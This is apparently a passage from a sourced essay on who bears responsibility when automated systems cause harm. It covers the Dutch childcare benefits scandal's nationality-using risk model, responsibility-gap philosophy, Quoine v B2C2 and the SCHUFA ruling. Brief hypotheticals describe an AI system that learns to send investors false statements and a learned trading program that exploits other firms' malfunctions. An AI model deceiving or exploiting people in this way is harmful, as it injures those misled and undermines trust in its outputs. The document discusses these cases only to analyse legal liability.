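The responsibility scale made people divide a fixed total between the decision-maker and the adviser. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used cases closer to how banks use classifiers. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, a two-member lending team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and it was unclear which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was another human (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations), even when they imagined themselves as the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that an AI has less autonomy, which would also explain why Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI less when it was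 following orders. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, so their exact figures should be treated with more caution than those of Köbis or Leib and their colleagues.

A court can't assign a share of fault to a machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where a generative AI system had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a loss of data. At first, 36 per cent of them assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the company that deployed it, its user and the victim. In 27 to 73 per cent of these cases, depending on the method of calculation, they moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim. Many American states reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's own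 fault, so a victim who lost 100,000 dollars would receive 10,000 dollars less if jurors moved 10 percentage points of the AI's fault to the victim.

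## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the responsibility gap

Official inquiries took years to establish who had done what in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, whereas the participants in these experiments could read it in a few lines. During the 2010s, the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. According to *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022), the agency made families repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature, and some of these families had their children taken into care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

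The agency had used a classifier to choose which claims to check. Since 2004, philosophers have debated whether learning machines can cause harm that nobody is to blame for. The Dutch case is a good test because many of the documents are public.

### How the model chose claims

The agency paid childcare benefit in advance and corrected the amount later, so parents could easily receive too much, by mistake or on purpose. From April 2013 to November 2019, it ran a "risk classification model" every month on new and changed claims for childcare and rent benefit. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the childcare version in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020). The model learned from past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new claim a score between 0 and 1. It used several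 dozen features, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each round of training produced a scorecard listing the points for every feature. On the May 2018 scorecard, the nationality feature added 8 points or subtracted 1.

In principle, caseworkers checked every claim that scored above 0.8, and then the highest-scoring claims below that. If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 would imply that a needless check was four times as bad as a missed error, but there is no sign that anyone at the agency believed this. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), a junior finance minister, told parliament that the number of checks depended on how many staff were available. The average score was 0.05, and more than nine in ten claims scored below 0.2.

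A claim labelled "incorrect" was not necessarily fraudulent, and the label depended on how the agency handled claims. The State Secretary admitted that the agency sometimes cut a correct benefit when parents didn't send documents or the agency didn't record them properly. Later versions of the model learned partly from claims that earlier versions had selected, so some of their examples of incorrect claims were probably correct claims with missing paperwork.

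Employees included nationality in the model for two reasons. A gang had recently claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians who didn't live in the Netherlands, and staff had found more errors in claims by people without Dutch nationality. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model had no feature for that. It recorded only whether the claimant was Dutch, and it counted people with a second nationality as Dutch. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International called discrimination central to the system's design from the start.

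As the model was trained on more correct claims by foreigners, nationality became a weaker predictor of errors, and the agency removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. But the model also used the age of the claimant's citizen service number. According to the agency's documentation, this feature was meant to show how long someone had been in the country, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that it was linked to nationality. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those the agency checked.

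Accounts differ on what the caseworkers saw. According to the 2021 letter, they knew neither why they had received a claim nor its score, while Sattlegger and colleagues write that they saw the total score. If the letter is right, the score itself couldn't have prejudiced a caseworker, although the caseworker might still have guessed that something about the claim looked wrong.

### What the model added to the harm

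Selection by the model delayed payments. New claimants sometimes waited months for their money, which could put them in financial difficulty, and existing claimants waited for any increase. The agency's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counts almost 93,000 selected claims, of which about 26,000 were for childcare. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The agency therefore delayed roughly 28,000 to 37,000 claims without then reducing or stopping the benefit.

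The ruinous repayments had another source, the agency's strict application of the law. Until the end of 2019, a caseworker could stop and reclaim a childcare benefit because the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. If a parent received 10,000 euros and paid only 1,900 of the 2,000 euros she had to contribute, the agency could demand the whole 10,000 back. The agency said it used the model to catch errors early and spare people large repayments, but under this rule an early check could itself lead to one.

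The study tested whether the model's cases fared worse than others by comparing 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that the agency had checked because the benefit was high. Agency staff who had never handled the model's cases read the files, and two professors reviewed the design and results.

| What happened | Selected by the model | Checked because the benefit was high |
|---|---|---|
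| Agency telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Agency sent a reminder after an incomplete reply or none | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Caseworker marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Agency entered the parent in its fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Government later recognised the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

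The study found no sign that caseworkers treated the model's cases more harshly, apart from marking more parents for future checks. But the researchers drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased claims from each group, so the comparison can't show whether claims selected by the model were stopped or reduced more often. The two groups were also not fully independent, because the agency had used data prepared for the model when it selected claims with high benefits. The researchers did not examine whether the model had been right to select anyone.

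Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected, the government had recognised about 5,500 as victims by January 2024. Many other victims came under suspicion in other ways. For example, a special team investigated childcare providers it suspected of organised fraud, along with the parents who used them. The agency did add the model's scores to some fraud investigations. According to the accountancy firm PwC, whose 2023 findings the study summarises, sharing the scores with other bodies did not directly lead to cuts.

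The law and the way the agency applied it determined how much a family lost, while the model influenced which families were exposed to that loss. If the agency had chosen the same number of claims for review at random, the same rule would still have ruined some people, though probably fewer overall and fewer single parents and foreigners.

### Findings and compensation up to 2026

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the agency had broken data protection law by keeping the second nationalities of Dutch claimants, using nationality in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority also found the last two practices discriminatory. Sattlegger and colleagues mention a case in which suspicions about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led the agency to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian claimants. The authority treats such searches separately from the model because officials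 chose the nationality themselves.

The authority held the finance minister legally responsible for the data and fined him in 2021. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that nobody had corrected the model for statistical bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

In June 2026 Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie* summarised an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them 30,000 euros or more. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

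Nearly all individual assessments were complete by 2026, according to the government's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026*. But many parents were still waiting for further damages. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen* (2026) reported that one foundation handling these claims was completing about 300 a month, but needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. The government had promised to review the cases of all the children taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review was not going ahead for now.

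The courts are still deciding how far the state's liability extends. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions dated 3 December 2026, describes a case that the children of an affected parent brought in The Hague. The court held the state liable for the harm the children had suffered.

### Who had control and knowledge

Legislators and ministers controlled the rules. They created a system that paid first and checked later, and from 2011 they pressed the agency to fight fraud. According to Sattlegger and colleagues, the social affairs ministry also wanted the agency to fund enforcement from repayments and fines. Most legislators had little chance to learn how the model worked before November 2021, when parliament first received a detailed description. But they could foresee without it that a strict repayment rule could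 ruin families. Ignorance is a poor excuse after 2017, when the National Ombudsman concluded that the agency's approach was disproportionately harsh.

Judges also had some control. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the agency's all-or-nothing reading of the law. This gave everyone below it a partial excuse for the repayments, but not for how the agency chose whom to check.

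The agency's managers could have stopped the model at any time. They stopped using it in November 2019 because they needed the staff to deal with objections and complaints. In 2013 the deputy ombudsman had questioned the use of nationality. After hearing the agency's explanation, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Managers then evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money it brought in. The state secretary conceded that they had thought too little about its purpose and its output as a whole.

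In late 2019 the agency described the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims to an advisory committee, and poor, single and foreign parents were plainly over-represented. The agency could have drawn up such a list years earlier from data it already had. The managers' ignorance is therefore like that of the man in the first section who pressed a button beneath a warning sign. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would hardly reduce their blame, because the precaution would have taken so little effort.

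Employees and data specialists at the agency built the model and chose nationality as a feature, so they can't say that the program began using it without their knowledge. Sattlegger and colleagues argue that because the model kept learning, its weights changed without enough human understanding or oversight. That is a fair criticism of the oversight, but the builders could have understood the model. Every scorecard listed the features and their points, and the data protection authority's investigators found nationality on them years later. The builders may not have known how harshly the agency would treat an honest mistake in a claim they had helped to select.

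Caseworkers had the least control. They had to assess whatever claims they received, under rules that left little room for leniency, and they couldn't see why a claim had reached them. But they knew what stopping a benefit could do to a family, and they had some discretion. For example, they could telephone a parent, and their instructions didn't settle when to mark someone for future checks. In some procedures the agency stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder letter, although the law required it to wait until the letter's deadline had passed. Whoever designed those procedures is more to blame for them than the caseworkers who followed them.

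### Matthias's argument and Sparrow's

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. The argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine can change its own rules while in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
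3. The machine itself can't bear responsibility.
4. People use such machines, and some of them cause harm.

So nobody is responsible for some of this harm. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe three of Matthias's examples in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. A lift that adapts to its users leaves an executive stranded, a program for diagnosing lung cancer raises too many false alarms, and a toy robot that is learning its way around a new home injures a child. Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic and that society would therefore have to face the responsibility gap.

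The second premise doesn't fit the Dutch model. Its builders could read each scorecard before using it, and the model changed only when they retrained it. The premise would fit a large neural network better, since no short list of points explains such a network's scores. But even with a neural network, the agency could have counted the people it selected.

The first premise depends on how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but is clearly to blame if it bites somebody. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, many apparent gaps disappear. The rest involve kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected, which we usually call accidents whether or not a machine was involved.

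Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon decides to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers can't foresee all its choices, and they may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. The commander ordered the attack but did not choose this target. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nothing we did to it would count as punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths. He used the gap to argue for a prohibition, though Matthias had described it as a problem we may have to live with.

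In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze quotes a broader prohibition from a 1979 IBM slide: a computer must never make a management decision, because it "can never be held accountable". The Dutch agency could say it had obeyed this rule, since a caseworker decided every claim the model selected. The caseworkers' involvement didn't prevent the harm, because choosing whom to check was already a decision with serious consequences.

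### Replies to the argument

One reply is that whoever uses an unpredictable machine is responsible for taking the risk. Sparrow's commander chose a weapon that might pick its own targets, just as a commander might choose artillery that sometimes misses. Sparrow answered that this treats the weapon as if it weren't autonomous. This answer seems weak, because we can blame someone for releasing a dangerous thing however independently it then behaves. A better objection is that some risks are reasonable. If a hospital tests a classifier thoroughly and it still fails in a way nobody expected, the hospital may have done nothing wrong. The Dutch agency is not in this position, because it completed the required data protection assessment of its model only in March 2021, after it had stopped using the model.

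Somebody could also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Goetze argues for a less formal arrangement, comparing the makers and users of a system with parents. We expect parents to apologise, explain and put things right when their child causes harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Such an arrangement gives victims someone to turn to, and Dutch ministers already work under a version of it, since they answer to parliament for what their officials do. But resigning over a caseworker's mistake doesn't make a minister blameworthy for it, and the arrangement does little to identify the person who should have acted differently.

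Other critics say that the real difficulty is much older than learning machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, each one's share may seem too small to justify blame. This describes the Dutch case much better than Matthias's argument does. A family was ruined only because legislators had written a strict law, the agency applied it strictly, the model selected the claim or someone else did, and a caseworker found an error. (The formal gap at the hospital with two readers had a similar cause.)

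Having many contributors does not necessarily make any of them blameless, though. The managers' failure to look at the model's output would be just as serious if fewer people had been involved. A classifier may still make the problem worse by adding builders and data specialists to the people involved, and by hiding one person's choice from the next. Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest that it may also lead observers to blame the deployer less.

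Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four responsibility gaps, and that a remedy for one may not help with the others. All four are recognisable in the Dutch case, and each suggests a different remedy:

| Gap | What is missing | Example from the Dutch case | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Each official contributed only part of a family's loss | Give named managers a duty to check the output |
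| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in a decision | Caseworkers didn't know why they had received a claim | Show caseworkers the reasons for selection |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | Parliament learned in detail how the model worked only in 2021 | Publish the features and test results |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm and able to fulfil it | Evaluations covered the money recovered but not who was selected | Require regular checks of who is selected |

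The culpability gap is the least convincing of the four in this case, because the managers met both conditions for blame. The gap in public accountability was real, and compensation doesn't close it, because a parent can receive 30,000 euros and still not know why the agency picked her claim.

Officials are still working on the fourth gap. By the end of 2024, the agency was testing a new selection model for rent benefit because it receives too many claims to check them all by hand. It planned to finish assessing the model's effects on human rights before using it regularly. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

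### Agency laundering

If people can usually be blamed for what their systems do, they have a motive to make it look as if they aren't responsible. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. In their example, a department chair who wants to abolish a subject appoints a committee of people certain to abolish it, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided.

On their definition, someone launders their agency if they are morally responsible for a matter, give a person or process a causal role in it, and present that person or process as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability. Doing so must also obscure their own causal role, and as a result they must fail to account for what they are responsible for. A chair who sets up the same committee out of a real commitment to democracy, and openly defends that choice, hasn't laundered their agency, even if the result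 is the same.

The description fits how the agency chose claims to check. The agency was responsible for choosing fairly, and it gave the model a large part in the choice. The employees' belief that foreigners made more mistakes became a feature in the model and contributed to the risk scores. A parent who asked why the agency was checking her couldn't find out from her caseworker, who didn't know either. In 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it didn't use nationality to select childcare claimants for extra checks. The agency's director didn't correct this until April 2019.

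It is less clear that anybody intended the model to hide the choice. The 2017 statement falsely described how the agency selected people, but the agency could have given a false description without a model. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering has to be intentional. If it does have to be, the evidence is too weak to accuse the builders of it, since they seem to have thought of nationality as another useful predictor.

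Officials blamed the repayments on the law rather than the model. Sattlegger and colleagues quote a former director of the agency as saying that there was "hardly any room for maneuver". People can launder their agency through a law as well as through a computer, but laundering is a poor description of the repayments because the officials' excuse was partly true while the highest court interpreted the law as they did.

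Appealing to the responsibility gap can itself be a form of laundering. Rubel and colleagues imagine that the maker of Matthias's toy sold it without testing whether it could knock a toddler over. If the maker then said nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do, it would be hiding its own failure to test. A Dutch manager who gave the excuse that the model was self-learning would be doing much the same, because the agency had the scorecards and never looked closely enough at whom they selected.

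They contrast this with *Loomis*, in which a Wisconsin judge saw a computer-generated risk score before passing sentence. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores but required them to support the sentence with other, independent factors, so the judge still had to account for the sentence. Dutch caseworkers also needed independent grounds to cut a benefit, but nobody had to tell the parent why she was checked.

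### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This person shields the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. A typical case would be a safety driver in a self-driving car who has too little time to take over before an accident.

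The Dutch caseworkers could have ended up taking the blame. Officials stressed in letters and reports that caseworkers, not the model, made every decision about people's benefits. This is true, but it places responsibility on the people who knew least about why they were making those decisions. In the lending-team experiments, an employee got a larger share of the blame when working with an AI colleague, which suggests that the public might have accepted the officials' account. In the end, the inquiries mostly blamed the agency and the politicians.

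The parents bore the blame, at least until the scandal became public. Calling them a "moral crumple zone" stretches Elish's term, because they weren't operating the system, but they had a formal duty to supply correct information and very little control over what followed from a mistake. The agency could label a parent as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", and could then refuse to let her repay in affordable instalments. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek*, it attached this label to 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare claims that the model selected, about 12 per cent. During some periods, any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label, whatever the parent had known or intended.

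## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when a program trades

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what someone had known about thirteen cryptocurrency trades that computers made around midnight, when no human was watching. As far as the judges were aware, nobody had argued before that a mistake invalidated a contract made by trading algorithms. Unlike a classifier that learns from examples, the seller's program followed fixed rules that a person had written, so the court could ask the man who wrote them what he had been thinking.

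### A forgotten password and a price of 10 bitcoin

Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether. It also placed many of the buy and sell orders itself, through a program that based its prices on those at other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to the outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the remaining orders ran out.

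B2C2, a trading firm, used software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether, to use when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. The software seems to have sent offers at the fallback price regularly, and in normal conditions nobody accepted them.

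On 19 April the shortage of orders caused Quoine's system to flag two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's. The two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. One of them, a firm called Pulsar, owned only about 13.5 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although filled orders were irreversible under its own terms, and B2C2 sued.

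### Why the law needed someone's knowledge

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which applies when one party to a contract is mistaken and the other knows it or, in some cases, should know it. Singapore law has two versions of the doctrine. Under the common law, the contract is void if the mistake concerns a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other party actually knew about it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. Under the more flexible rules called equity, it is enough that a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known, but that party must also have acted unconscionably. The contract then stands unless the mistaken party has it set aside.

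Without the requirement of knowledge, anyone who regretted a bargain could claim to have misunderstood it. The doctrine is narrow even when the other party knows of a mistake. The court discussed an English case from 1871 in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy a farmer's oats, thinking they were old when they were new. The trainer had to keep to the contract even if the farmer knew he thought the oats were old. He could escape it only if the farmer knew the trainer believed the contract itself promised old oats.

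In B2C2's case, nobody on either side knew about the trades until after they had happened. If only knowledge at the time of the trades counted, a firm could escape the doctrine by trading through a program. Quoine proposed that the court imagine the parties meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the trades. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, rejected this as artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without such a meeting.

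According to SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* (2019), Thorley also refused to treat the programs as the parties' legal agents. He compared them to a kitchen blender and said they had "no mind of their own". The knowledge that matters with a blender is that of the cook, who is there when it runs, but Thorley thought that with trading software it was the programmer's, because the programmer caused the software to work as it did.

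### What Boonen knew

Four of the five appeal judges agreed with Thorley that the programmer's knowledge mattered. Under their test, a court first asks whether the programmer, when writing the program, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer. It then asks whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. Knowing about the type of mistake is enough, even if the programmer didn't foresee the particular one. This is the less demanding view in the first section's dispute about how specific knowledge has to be.

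Boonen had first set the fallback price at what the judgment calls "a very high number", then lowered it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He knew that the exchange might run out of orders and that somebody's error could be the cause, but he thought there could be other causes too. He also thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and never considered customers who had borrowed ether. Thorley called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority accepted his findings. Boonen probably didn't intend to exploit a mistake under the formal intention test either, since the software needed a fallback price whether or not anyone accepted it.

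What someone learns after the program is written also counts, if they learn it before the contract is made. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that Quoine's program had failed, and had left his software running to profit from the failure, the court could have counted that knowledge against B2C2. The same would apply to anyone else running the software. Boonen changed the code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's slip, but Thorley accepted that he knew nothing about the slip. On the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine argued that the email showed he knew there had been a mistake. The majority replied that he sent it after the contracts were made, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a mistake would hardly have reacted that way.

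The word "only" makes the test hard to meet. Suppose a programmer expects 99 of every 100 people who accept an absurd price to have faulty software and one to be caught in a market panic. Taken literally, the test protects this programmer, who expects to profit almost entirely from other people's errors.

Another reason the majority rejected the common-law defence was that there was no mistake about a term of the contract. The price was the one at which the programs were set to trade in those conditions. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

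### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that the common-law defence failed, but would have let Quoine reverse the trades in equity. He thought the majority's approach required Boonen either to foresee these particular trades or to believe that every trade at his price had to be a mistake. Mance would instead have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he thought the only possible answer was that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen's software was connected to fifteen exchanges, so he could see that nothing extraordinary had happened in the wider market.

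Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look for either side, and could have bargained for a right to review trades. Mance answered that the law gives relief for mistakes in many situations that parties could also have covered in their contract.

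His solution seems fairer to the two customers, and it would not require proof that B2C2 had done anything wrong before the trades. He thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the bitcoin once it knew about the error. But this works only if someone can undo the harm, as B2C2 could by returning the bitcoin the next morning. For harm that can't be undone, such as when a hospital leaves an illness untreated for months, what people knew beforehand still matters.

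Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, thinks the courts reached the right result but were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. He suggests that courts first ask, as in American contract law, whether the party using the program had accepted the risk of what it might do. His criticism applies more to Thorley's ruling than to the appeal decision, since the majority on appeal also allowed for the knowledge of whoever was running the program. But Boonen was both B2C2's director and its programmer, so the court didn't have to decide what happens when a manager knows something that the programmer doesn't.

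### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority defined a deterministic algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input. They added that B2C2's software would do just what Boonen had programmed it to do and couldn't develop its own responses. Both descriptions fit B2C2's software, but only the first clearly fits a trained classifier. Once trained, the X-ray classifier from the earlier sections gives the same image the same scores every time, so it is deterministic by the majority's definition. But no programmer chose the rule that produces those scores, so there is much less reason to examine the programmer's mind.

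Conversely, a programmer could write a rule that adds a small random amount to each price. The program would then not be deterministic, but the programmer would still know exactly what it was for. Whether somebody wrote the rule therefore matters more for attributing knowledge than whether the program is deterministic.

Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a program on past trades to earn as much as possible, and the program had learned to ask 250 times the market price whenever orders were scarce. No line of code would contain that price, and the developer could truthfully deny having chosen it. A court could still ask what the developer knew about the data. If the data included trades that made huge profits from other firms' malfunctions, and the developer kept them in so that the program would learn to make similar trades, this would be close to writing a rule to exploit mistakes.

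The training objective would usually reveal less, because nearly every trading firm wants profit. It would reveal more if the developer had considered excluding profits from obvious errors and decided against it.

A court may do best to look for knowledge in the decision to deploy the program. If B2C2 had tested the program in a simulated market with few orders, it would have seen the absurd offers. It would then have known, as Boonen did, what the program does in such conditions, even if nobody could explain how it arrived at the price. The majority's rule about later knowledge would also cover a firm that noticed the pattern after a month and left the program running. If a firm never ran such a test, the court would have to decide whether a reasonable firm would have.

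A firm might therefore prefer not to know. A trader who gives a learning program only a goal, as people did when they set a dial in the die-roll game, can say that he never thought about anyone's mistakes. The rule about deliberately ignoring the obvious applies only if he suspected something. In equity, a court can rely on what he should have known, but it must also find that he acted unconscionably, and an earlier Singapore decision based that finding on what the person actually knew. So a developer who was only careless might escape both versions of the doctrine. Mance's test would need less adapting to learned programs, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the rule.

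### Law reform up to 2026

Thorley expected the law to develop, especially for artificial intelligence that could be "said to have a mind of its own". The majority thought existing law could deal with the case before them, but that algorithmic trading might eventually need legislation. Cheong and Zou, writing in the *UNSW Law Journal*, say this avoided the harder problem of algorithms that develop responses independently of their initial programming. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* says there is a gap in the law on whose mental state counts in such cases.

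The Law Commission is an official body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms. Its *Smart contracts* summarises its November 2021 advice, which concluded that existing law could support contracts that run automatically as computer programs. In a commentary on that advice, the law firm Burges Salmon cited the Singapore case as an example of how courts will look to the programmer of a deterministic algorithm.

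The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) discusses learned systems using an example from criminal law. A company lets an AI system send investors messages that nobody checks, and the system learns that false statements persuade more investors. It is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, but the system can't commit a crime, and the company didn't know that the statements were false. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. Without that proof, nobody would be criminally liable.

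The paper proposes no reforms and says that such gaps may be acceptable, since the law already leaves no one liable for some harms. It mentions the difficulty that the company knew the system was making statements, but not that it was making any particular one. The Singapore majority would probably have worried less about this, because they required knowledge only of a type of mistake. A criminal court has good reason to be stricter, since it can punish people.

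In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on unintended harms from AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the taskforce thinks existing English law can resolve most disputes about such harms. English judges have adopted earlier statements from the taskforce, although this one is not itself law.

Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the taskforce's view of deceit. Someone who uses AI to generate a false statement is liable only if they knew enough about its "parameters" and intended others to act on it, or if they were reckless about whether it was true. This resembles the Singapore test because the user apparently need not have known the exact words. How much knowledge is enough will probably depend on what the user saw in testing and the instructions they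 gave.

By contrast, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the taskforce's January 2026 draft defined AI as autonomous technology, meaning that its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque and users have limited control over it. A large trained classifier could meet this definition even if it always gave the same output for the same input.

International rules may make the distinction between deterministic and non-deterministic systems less important. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations' trade law body (UNCITRAL) wrote for countries to adopt, covers both. It has one article on attributing a system's actions and another on unexpected actions. In a working paper, UNCITRAL acknowledges that it may be difficult to trace an autonomous system's output to the will of a particular party.

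Firms can also settle some of these questions in advance, as the Singapore majority suggested. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard terms for doing so, though the European Law Institute had not yet approved them in May 2026. Such terms can divide the risk between two trading firms, but a loan applicant usually has no contract with the company that calculated her score.

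## SCHUFA and Workday: whether the maker or the user of a score decides

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court documents, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency with which she had no contract. When she asked SCHUFA about its assessment, it gave her the score and outlined its methods in general terms. It refused to disclose which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

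The American software company Workday has given a similar answer to job applicants who blame its screening tools for their rejections. In both disputes one firm produces a score and another acts on it, and courts in Luxembourg and San Francisco have declined to treat the producer as a mere supplier. The American court, however, has so far had to assume that the applicants' allegations are true.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

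SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken the law. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

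Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene.

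In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR for the first time, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judges had to determine whether there was a decision, whether it was solely automated, and whether its effect on OQ was significant enough. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges held that the word is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

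The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the lender generally wouldn't have had it. They also saw a risk that firms would get around Article 22 if producing a score counted only as preparation for someone else's decision.

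A lender that applies its own costs to an agency's score controls only part of the outcome, because the agency's method also affects who is refused. The ruling may therefore be less hard on SCHUFA than it seems, even though SCHUFA did what Harrell and Jeffrey recommended by reporting a probability and leaving the choice to the user. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than a 5 per cent chance of default, which implies that a default is 19 times as bad for it as losing a good customer. If an agency overstates the odds of default threefold for people who have recently moved house, someone whose true chance of default is 2 per cent will score about 6 per cent. The agency's error will lead the lender to refuse her, even though her true risk is below the lender's threshold.

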